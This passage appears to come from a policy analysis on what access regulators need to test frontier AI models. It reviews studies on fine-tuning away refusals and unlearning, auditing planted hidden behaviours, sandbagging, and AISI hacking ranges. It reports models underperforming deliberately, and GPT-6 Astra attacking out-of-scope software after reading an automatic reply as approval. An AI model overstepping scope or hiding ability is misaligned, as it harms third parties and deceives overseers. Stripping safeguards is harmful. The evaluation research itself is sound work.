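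The figure of 64 out of 65 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. All the models came from one original, and most came in groups of eight from the same training run, so the evidence is closer to eight observations than to 65. An estimate can also be safe simply because it is high. A tester who did no fine-tuning and assumed that every model retained all the original's knowledge would have estimated each score at 0.70, which is above the best prompt result for every unlearned model in the table. A regulator examining a commercial model may have no untreated original to copy a score from, so fine-tuning would still be informative, but it could greatly overstate what users can reach.

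Fine-tuning did not always beat prompt attacks on models whose developers had suppressed nothing. The original Llama model scored 0.75 under the best prompt attack and 0.71 under the best tampering attack. In a parallel experiment, Che and colleagues measured how often each attack made nine models comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning at least matched the best of the five prompt attacks on the eight models trained to refuse such requests, but did worse on the ninth, which its makers had trained to comply with everything. These are only two cases, and the difference in the first is small, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning does better by undoing earlier training.

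The strongest evidence against using fine-tuning to estimate the most that prompts can achieve comes from Cascade, a commercial attack that prompts a model over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning generally did no better than Cascade against refusal-trained models. A regulator who had relied on such an estimate for these models in 2025 would already have been wrong about an existing product. Models that were more vulnerable to tampering were also more vulnerable to Cascade, so the tampering results still helped show which models were weakest.

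Che and colleagues also checked the same models on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, and the amount that tampering raised a model's WMDP score did not reliably predict its score there. They studied only one family of 8-billion-weight models and warn that others may behave differently. Multiple-choice biology questions are also a poor substitute for testing whether a model can hack a network, which takes a long chain of decisions.

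For a closed model, fine-tuning is most informative when the score stays low. If several attempts at fine-tuning on the right task leave the score near chance, a prompt is unlikely to do much better, and the company has better evidence of safety than failed prompts could give it. If the score jumps, the regulator knows the ability is there but still has to find out whether any user could reach it, which it could do by putting more effort into prompting for that skill.

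### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before publishing the roughly 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI had filtered the model's training data and trained it to refuse harmful requests, but nobody had deliberately removed a skill from it, as Che and colleagues did with Llama. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as someone who has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build such a model from scratch.

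The team first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking. The biology tests compared the results with those of human experts and of o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
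|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline | Lower |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the baseline | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the baseline | One point higher |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline | Lower |

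The biggest change was on the long written questions, where the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. A regulator could see much of the effect of removing refusals by querying a helpful-only version, and OpenAI says it has made such versions of other recent models. The browser is partly scaffolding, although the team also trained the model to use it better.

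Fine-tuning added little to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the gain was within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3. In simulated networks, no version completed an attack unaided. Other methods, including fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than 4 points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its mistakes were mostly general, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands.

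Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could go without further training. They fitted this curve to the results:

share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α adjusts for repeated attempts often failing for the same reason. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone privately searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. For this model, repeated attempts might have raised the hacking score more than a large training budget did, and anyone who can send prompts can make them.

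The study probably did not find the model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues list as limitations the small training sets, the simple scaffolding and the possibility that further training on biology texts would have added knowledge. The hacking result also comes from a 2025 model with limited general skill at long tasks, and the same training could add more to a model without that weakness.

Wallace and colleagues gave particular weight to what releasing gpt-oss would add to models that anyone could already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, and about the same as o3. Two more open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss and concluded that its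 release would not significantly advance what was available. That conclusion therefore depended partly on which models other companies released during the testing. OpenAI may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging risk this way. If each release adds only a little to the last, open models can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important. A regulator that judges a model against existing ones would also need an absolute limit.

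METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's own table lists eight. One of OpenAI's changes was to train the model on examples closer to the lab-protocol test. METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it weighs all the evidence together. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not how OpenAI got from them to its verdict.

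OpenAI asked METR for suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should publish the weights. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out organisations with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. Anyone could then get the new capability by downloading a file, without the money or skill to produce it. A regulator assessing who could gain a capability from an open-weight model should therefore count everyone who could use somebody else's retrained version.

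### Stripping refusals through open weights or a service

If a model already has the dangerous knowledge, its training to refuse may be the only obstacle. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this training withstands tampering in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had received extra protection. It used nine kinds of tampering, searching through many settings for each, and counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

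Every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Preliminary tests on larger models gave similar results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the models that look most harmful can be nearly useless. Qwen3-8B's score on the general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when the team looked only for the most harmful answers. TamperBench measures the loss of refusals and does not test whether the models had hidden knowledge, so it supports a demand for a helpful-only version more directly than a demand to fine-tune.

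The same benchmark gives some idea of how a fine-tuning service differs from published weights. Hossain and colleagues note that a provider can control how customers train a model and repair it afterwards, while a developer who has published the weights can do neither. They also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. The result for Qwen3-8B rose to 0.56 without protection, but only to 0.07 after they had tuned a defence against the attack. On a raw version of Llama-3-8B, the defence lowered the result only from 0.56 to 0.41. None of the defences tuned this way held against the full-strength attack. The weaker attack was an experiment on open models, but a provider could impose similar limits on its customers.

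The evidence from real fine-tuning services is less reassuring. Che and colleagues cite 2023 research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples overcame the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed model. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that customers can disguise harmful training data to get it past a provider's filters. In the TamperBench experiments, even harmless training data weakened refusals, so a customer could accidentally remove some of a model's protection.

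A regulator can test this route without legal powers by signing up for the service and fine-tuning the model within the company's rules. If the skill appears, customers can reach it too, so the company can no longer object that only a regulator could bring it out. If the service rejects the training data or the skill does not appear, that objection becomes more plausible, though a more devious customer might still succeed.

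### Theft and the developer's own staff

If a closed model has no fine-tuning service, outsiders can change its weights only after stealing them, and they would then need hardware and training skill. The Llama results suggest that the training can be cheap if the developer has only suppressed the knowledge, while the gpt-oss results suggest that even an expensive effort may add little to a skill the model never had. Stealing a model also adds little danger in biology unless it is better there than the best open-weight models, though it could add a lot if the model is far ahead of them.

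A regulator that cites the risk of theft to justify deeper access therefore needs evidence about the company's security as well as the model's abilities. The Commission may already have some of this evidence, because its information requests of August 2026 asked some developers how they protect their models from theft. The risk of theft better justifies demanding to fine-tune the model on the company's own machines than demanding a copy, which could itself be stolen.

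The developer's staff can change the weights at any time. Most capabilities they could bring out this way would stay inside the company, but a thief who stole a helpful-only version would not have to remove refusals. The company may also decide to develop the capability and sell it to selected customers, for example in a version for security professionals, so a capability that only fine-tuning reveals this year could be in a product next year. The regulator would have reason to learn about it early, but unless theft or misuse by staff is a current concern, it would usually have time to ask the company for its own fine-tuning results before demanding access.

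## The case that well-supported query testing is usually enough

When a regulator asks a company for fine-tuning results, the company may answer that the regulator has not yet tested the model properly with prompts. Good evidence supports this answer. GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software flaws once it had better tools and more attempts. OpenAI gained almost nothing by training gpt-oss to hack, and five worked examples in a prompt drew more hidden knowledge out of Qwen3-32B than fine-tuning did.

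On this view, most reported failures of query testing come from too little effort. The testers wrote a few prompts by hand, stopped early or capped the model's computing budget, and more and better querying would have fixed the problem. AISI reports that raising that cap changes how capable a model looks, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the best models seem to improve.

The argument also fits the most common threat, misuse by people who can only send prompts. To rebut the argument, a regulator needs evidence that deeper access finds things good prompting misses. For years, researchers could compare the two methods on only a handful of models with planted behaviors.

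### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours to find out which tools help a tester discover them. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 quirks. Some quirks, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise for any work that an Anthropic researcher submits.

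Each quirk comes in four versions. The researchers planted it either by fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or by fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as behaving that way. Many of the models then described their quirk when asked, which made them too easy to audit, so the researchers trained them again to stop. One form of this training used only examples of unrevealing answers, while a tougher form, called KTO, also used the revealing answers as examples of what to avoid.

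An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then named ten behaviours the model might be hiding, and another model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set and more than 11,000 in all.

In every set-up, the agent could chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Twelve set-ups each added one tool. Three of these tools changed the form of the query. Prefilling let the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling made the model write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion gave the model raw text to continue, without a chat format. A fourth tool supplied records of conversations from Petri,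 an existing program that puts models through scenarios and looks for misconduct.

Five tools used the model's internals. Two steered its activations, one towards honesty and one towards the state the model is in when a prefilled answer begins to reveal the quirk. The other three translated activations into readable text, as labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, the network's likeliest next words partway through its calculation (the logit lens), or descriptions by a second model trained for that purpose (an activation oracle).

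The last three set-ups added scaffolding to prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, following the agent's hint if there was one, and returned all the answers together.

### What the tools added

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Query | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used unaided | Query, with control over the format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
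| Petri records | Query | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Query, with control over the format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Query, with control over the format | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Query, with control over the format | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The scaffolded and unscaffolded tools use the same access to the model, so the gap of 17 to 23 points between them comes from effort alone, which strongly supports the effort argument. Without the helper, the agent did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the model's first words, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

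All five tools that used model internals did worse than the three scaffolded query tools. On the easiest group of models, the five raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the KTO models they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. Steering towards honesty caused much of the loss, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. The other four tools average roughly 38% to 39%, a little better than chat alone.

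Reading internals did help in particular cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the quirk by chat in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. For the quirk of praising Anthropic researchers, no internals tool helped, while scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write as a user, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed that up.

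The comparison was somewhat unfair to the internals tools. Two of the steering tools worked on whatever the agent asked, but the other three only returned readings from 50 fixed, general prompts. The scaffolded query tools, by contrast, accepted hints and generated fresh prompts. A regulator could reasonably argue that a scaffolded tool for reading activations might have done better, though nobody has shown this on these models. Sheshadri and colleagues did put some effort into the internals tools, filtering out noise that would have overwhelmed the agent.

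### Where the gains disappear

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, and the four groups are equal in size, so it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the 28 models trained on conversations, where its advantage was small.

On the hardest group of models, those trained on conversations and then with KTO, success averaged 22.2% across the set-ups. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Better scaffolding closed the gap on models that were already fairly easy to audit, but it barely helped on the hard ones.

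This is probably because text completion brings out text like that in a model's training data. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's flaws will produce similar text from a blank prompt. But a commercial model with a worrying tendency may never have been trained on a description of it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which training method best imitates future frontier models, and they advise testing any tool on models trained by several methods.

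Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and the scoring was generous. The agent had ten guesses, and "flatters the user" would be a sensible guess about almost any chatbot. Every model in the set also had something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure false accusations, which caused the human blue team to fail in AISI's blind test of sandbagging.

Planting a behavior in a model can also leave accidental signs of the training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their KTO models added imaginary user replies to the end of their answers. They traced this to a bug that had replaced the assistant's words with the user's in about 11% of the KTO training pairs, then retrained the models and reran all the experiments. Their results also rest on one original model, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than a tendency that developed gradually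 in ordinary training. If so, detecting planted behaviors with tools that read internals was easier in AuditBench than detecting such tendencies would be in practice.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used edited prompts to find the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations with models that had nothing deliberately hidden in them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a small function that takes a maximum and a minimum and returns a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused the error. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

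They then asked an AI agent to predict, from the conversation alone, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Other agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. None of the three tools they tried improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted models. The result held for two examined models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change when another model spent a night searching for better settings. The tools' output usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but it identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

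A tester with query access would not need to make this prediction, because the tester could edit the prompt and observe the result. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point, which is why they barred their agents from editing the prompt. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about a regulator who can use both methods. But it suggests that success at reading the internals of planted models may not carry over to ordinary ones, which weakens the regulator's claim that access to internals would reveal what it is looking for.

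### The hidden-objective game

An earlier experiment seems to favour deeper access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, describes a game with human auditors. A red team trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this aim. Blue teams who did not know the aim tried to discover it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded.

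*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. With four teams and one failure, the game cannot separate the effect of the data from other differences between the teams, including how deeply they could look into the model. It is therefore not good evidence that reading activations or weights finds what prompts miss. It is better evidence for the value of training data samples, which a regulator can request without access to the model.

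The training data may have been unusually revealing in this game. Sheshadri and colleagues took from Marks and colleagues the idea of planting behaviour with documents, so some of the samples probably described the objective fairly directly. A commercial developer's data is far larger, and a tendency that emerged from rewards might not be described in any document. User sampling and text completion, which also come from the 2025 study, partly replaced access to the data on AuditBench's document-trained models by getting the models to reproduce similar text. Both methods worked through queries, but they required an interface that let the tester drop the chat format, which most commercial interfaces do not allow.

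### Serious hacking ability found with queries

The most persuasive support for the effort argument comes from commercial models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute gave the model goals, tools and network access and let it work. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

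AISI then used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a larger budget to produce a higher score.

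The model failed completely on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI was by then testing a newer version, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to better testing. But a regulator who had taken April's failure as a sign of hidden ability and demanded the weights would have been wrong about what was needed.

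In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy. It imitates a company's network with separate zones for offices, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. The designers did not plant a route through it. The model started without login credentials and had to recover the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research zone's administrator account. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

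Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median computing cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. Most of the effort went into the simulation, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A regulator choosing between a better test and a copy of the weights should keep this in mind, because it would still need the test to evaluate the copy.

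These results may overstate or understate the models' abilities. The network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could all improve them.

Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra was consistent with the developer's verdict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate on the easy tasks rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

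Queries also exposed conduct that nobody had asked for. In another AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. Astra sometimes asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and took that as approval. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation, and more prompting of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

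AISI ran both Astra evaluations with the developer's safeguards switched off, which a customer cannot do. Query testing of this quality therefore requires the company's cooperation or an order compelling it. It also carries risks. In an earlier exercise of 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off, AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access, as a capable human attacker would have. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI did not allow internet access for Zero Energy.

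### Reading a model and training it are different kinds of evidence

AISI's successes cannot show how often query testing fails, because the institute reported what prompting found without comparing it with what fine-tuning would have found in the same models. Astra needed little prompting once its filters were off, so its results are weak evidence about a model that underperforms or one whose developer has trained an ability down. Nobody knows how many commercial models are like that, so the "usually" in the effort argument rests on judgement rather than measurement.

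AuditBench has a different limitation, which determines how far the argument applies. Its agent had to discover what kind of behaviour a model was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could easily check a suspicion but struggled to form the right one. In one case, a model faked solutions to impossible coding problems. The autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming competitions, which was directly relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Varied prompts help with this search because they cover a wider range of behaviour.

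A regulator worried about a dangerous capability knows from the start what it is looking for, such as skill at hacking or biology, and needs to find out how much of it the model has. If the model does badly on a hundred varied prompts, it may be weak or it may be holding back, and a tool that is excellent at discovering odd behaviour can still leave the regulator unable to tell which.

Reading a model's internals also produces different evidence about that question than fine-tuning does. An activation that corresponds to software exploits shows that the network represents the subject, but not that the model can write a working exploit. The tester has to interpret the activation and check that interpretation against known examples. The advantage of reading internals is that it leaves the model exactly as the company supplied it.

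If a fine-tuned model breaks into the test network, anyone with the same access can repeat the run and see it happen. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the regulator has to show that the training did not teach it the skill. Editing the model's activations can bring out a hidden ability without training if the tester has honest answers to work from.

Each study therefore bears on some demands for access and not on others:

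| Study | What the testers were looking for | What it compared | Demand it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Planted behaviours | Prompts with reading and steering internals | Access to internals |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Causes of unplanted behaviour | Transcripts with reading internals | Access to internals |
| Marks and colleagues | A planted objective | Teams with and without training data | Training data |
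| AISI's blind test | Planted underperformance | Prompts and probes with fine-tuning | Training access |
| AISI's cyber tests | Hacking ability and conduct | Several models under similar prompting | None directly |

A company can fairly cite AuditBench against a demand to read its model's activations, but not against a demand to fine-tune the model, because none of the tools in AuditBench involved training the model. The relevant evidence on fine-tuning comes from AISI's blind test and the unlearning experiments of Che and colleagues. In both, fine-tuning brought out abilities that prompts had missed, but the models had been trained to hide or lose an ability.

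A regulator could apply this distinction to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy. Sol most likely wasn't capable enough, and the easiest way to check is to give it a larger budget and better scaffolding. If its score stayed at zero, reading its activations would probably reveal little more. Fine-tuning might be more informative, and AISI already has 23 successful Astra runs that could serve as demonstrations, though Sol might learn the skill from them rather than reveal that it already had it.

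## Lesser steps to try before a transfer of weights

If a regulator wanted to fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol on Astra's successful runs, OpenAI could do the training on its own machines and let the regulator test the result, so no copy of the weights would leave the company. A regulator who demands a copy has to explain why an arrangement like this would not be enough, which is the last of the four claims.

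### Six steps between a prompt and a copy

A helpful-only version of the model removes refusals, a common cause of failure in testing. If the dangerous skill then appears, the regulator needs no deeper access. The tester has to trust that this version otherwise matches the model on sale, because a developer may produce it with extra training that also reduces its ability. Running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would reveal a large loss of ability.

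Visible reasoning helps a tester find out why a model failed. Charnock and colleagues note that it can distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on what the model can do. The tester needs the raw text, not a summary, and must rely on the developer's word that it is complete. Even the complete text may not show the cause. The sandbagging models in AISI's blind test underperformed without writing out any reasoning.

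More time and higher rate limits deal with weak scaffolding and bad luck. Seeing the probabilities of output words also reduces the number of attempts needed. If the answer to a question is a single letter, one query can show that the model gives the right letter a 2% chance. Measuring that by counting answers would take hundreds of attempts. Reading the probability from one query doesn't work for a hacking task with thousands of steps. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing also has a drawback, because a model can change a good deal in the weeks before release and the tester has to trust that the version under test resembles the one the company will sell.

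If prompts cannot bring out an ability, the developer can fine-tune the model on the tester's data and return it for testing. This requires a lot of trust in the developer, because a model trained too briefly or with poor settings would still fail, and the failure would look like evidence of safety. The regulator could hide a check in the data, such as an invented word with an invented meaning. If the returned model can't define the word, the training did not work, but a correct definition would show only that some training took place, not that it was good enough.

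A restricted fine-tuning service lets the tester start the training, choose some of the settings and repeat the run. Repeated runs matter because results can vary as much as Qwen's did. The company's filters would probably reject training examples of hacking or weapons work, so it would have to lift them for the tester. The tester still cannot see what the service does with the data, but the company would find it harder to interfere unnoticed with twenty runs that a regulator starts without warning than with a single run by its own staff.

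Evaluators who work on a developer's premises can do things that a service doesn't support, such as reading and altering activations, computing gradients and running their own programs on its machines. But they have to trust that those machines hold the right model and that the staff who help them are candid.

A regulator need not try these steps in order, because the useful step depends on the suspected cause of failure. Three more weeks of prompting will do little about a refusal that a helpful-only version would remove in a day. That version will be of little use, however, if the model conceals its skill for some other reason.

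### What access the experiments needed

Researchers had the weights in most of the experiments described so far, usually because they had chosen models that anyone can download, but many of their methods needed less access than that.

| Experiment | What the researchers did to the model | Least access that could have supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Trained on good answers, or rewarded correct ones | Fine-tuning service |
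| AISI's blind test, phase two | Trained repeatedly on one correct solution | Fine-tuning service |
| Che and colleagues, strongest attacks | Trained on biology texts | Fine-tuning service without data filters |
| OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss | Reinforcement learning with a browser | Training run by the developer |
| *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* | Trained a few randomly chosen weights | Custom training run by the developer |
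| Le and colleagues | Set activations to their honest value | Access to internals, remotely or on site |
| Anthropic's test of Sonnet 4.5 | Pushed activations away from the idea of a test | Access to internals, remotely or on site |
| AuditBench, scaffolded text completion | Prompted without the chat format | Query interface that allows this |

The experiments that make the best case for fine-tuning could therefore have run through a fine-tuning service, so they support a demand for training access but not for the weights. A real service might not work as well as researchers' own machines, since it might require a minimum number of examples or hide settings that matter. But in the work on GPT-3.5, a closed model, ten examples overcame its refusals, which suggests that a service can be enough at least for removing refusals.

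A tester cannot alter activations through a fine-tuning service, which only takes in data and returns answers. The tester needs either an interface that runs their own code or permission to work inside the company. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried to alter a closed model's activations. In November OpenAI agreed to bring in researchers from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals, to help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Even so, a developer has now agreed to let outsiders analyse a closed model's internals from inside the company.

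### What outside evaluators have received

The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to a norm for outside testing. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. They also commit to giving those evaluators suitable access, information about the model and enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days.

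Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, about a quarter of the time the code considers appropriate. In that time, Apollo found that the early version underperformed when it had a motive. The short visit helps explain why Apollo called this finding preliminary.

Some developers have been more generous with depth of access than with time. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that UK AISI had worked with helpful-only models, prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, and the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. It also reported that AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer.

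METR's access grew fastest. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and received more evidence in writing and in conversation. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning.

Documents alone can support a critical finding. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), which had seen additional non-public material, wrote in the original version of its review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A regulator could reach a similar finding with an information request and skilled reviewers.

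### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for doing so. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version of the model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a copy of the released model's weights would not show a regulator what happened earlier in development or how the company's monitoring and procedures work.

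The first arrangements differ in depth. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes METR's terms at Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit lab Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give the details of Apollo's access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the details of Transluce's.

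| Arrangement | What the evaluators can use | What stays closed or needs the company's consent |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company hardware, offices and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, for six people | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning and rewards, and queries to versions saved during training, for six people over four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
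| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, internal alignment tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Any further access; publication of results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Anything outside that run |

Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen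 the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have had trouble making that case. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and could share its main conclusions freely.

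A regulator that relied on such a review would be citing evidence it could not see, and a judge would have little to examine. The European Commission could ask Anthropic for the unredacted version under Article 91, which lets it request information that a company has not agreed to publish. That request would be far easier to justify than one for the model itself.

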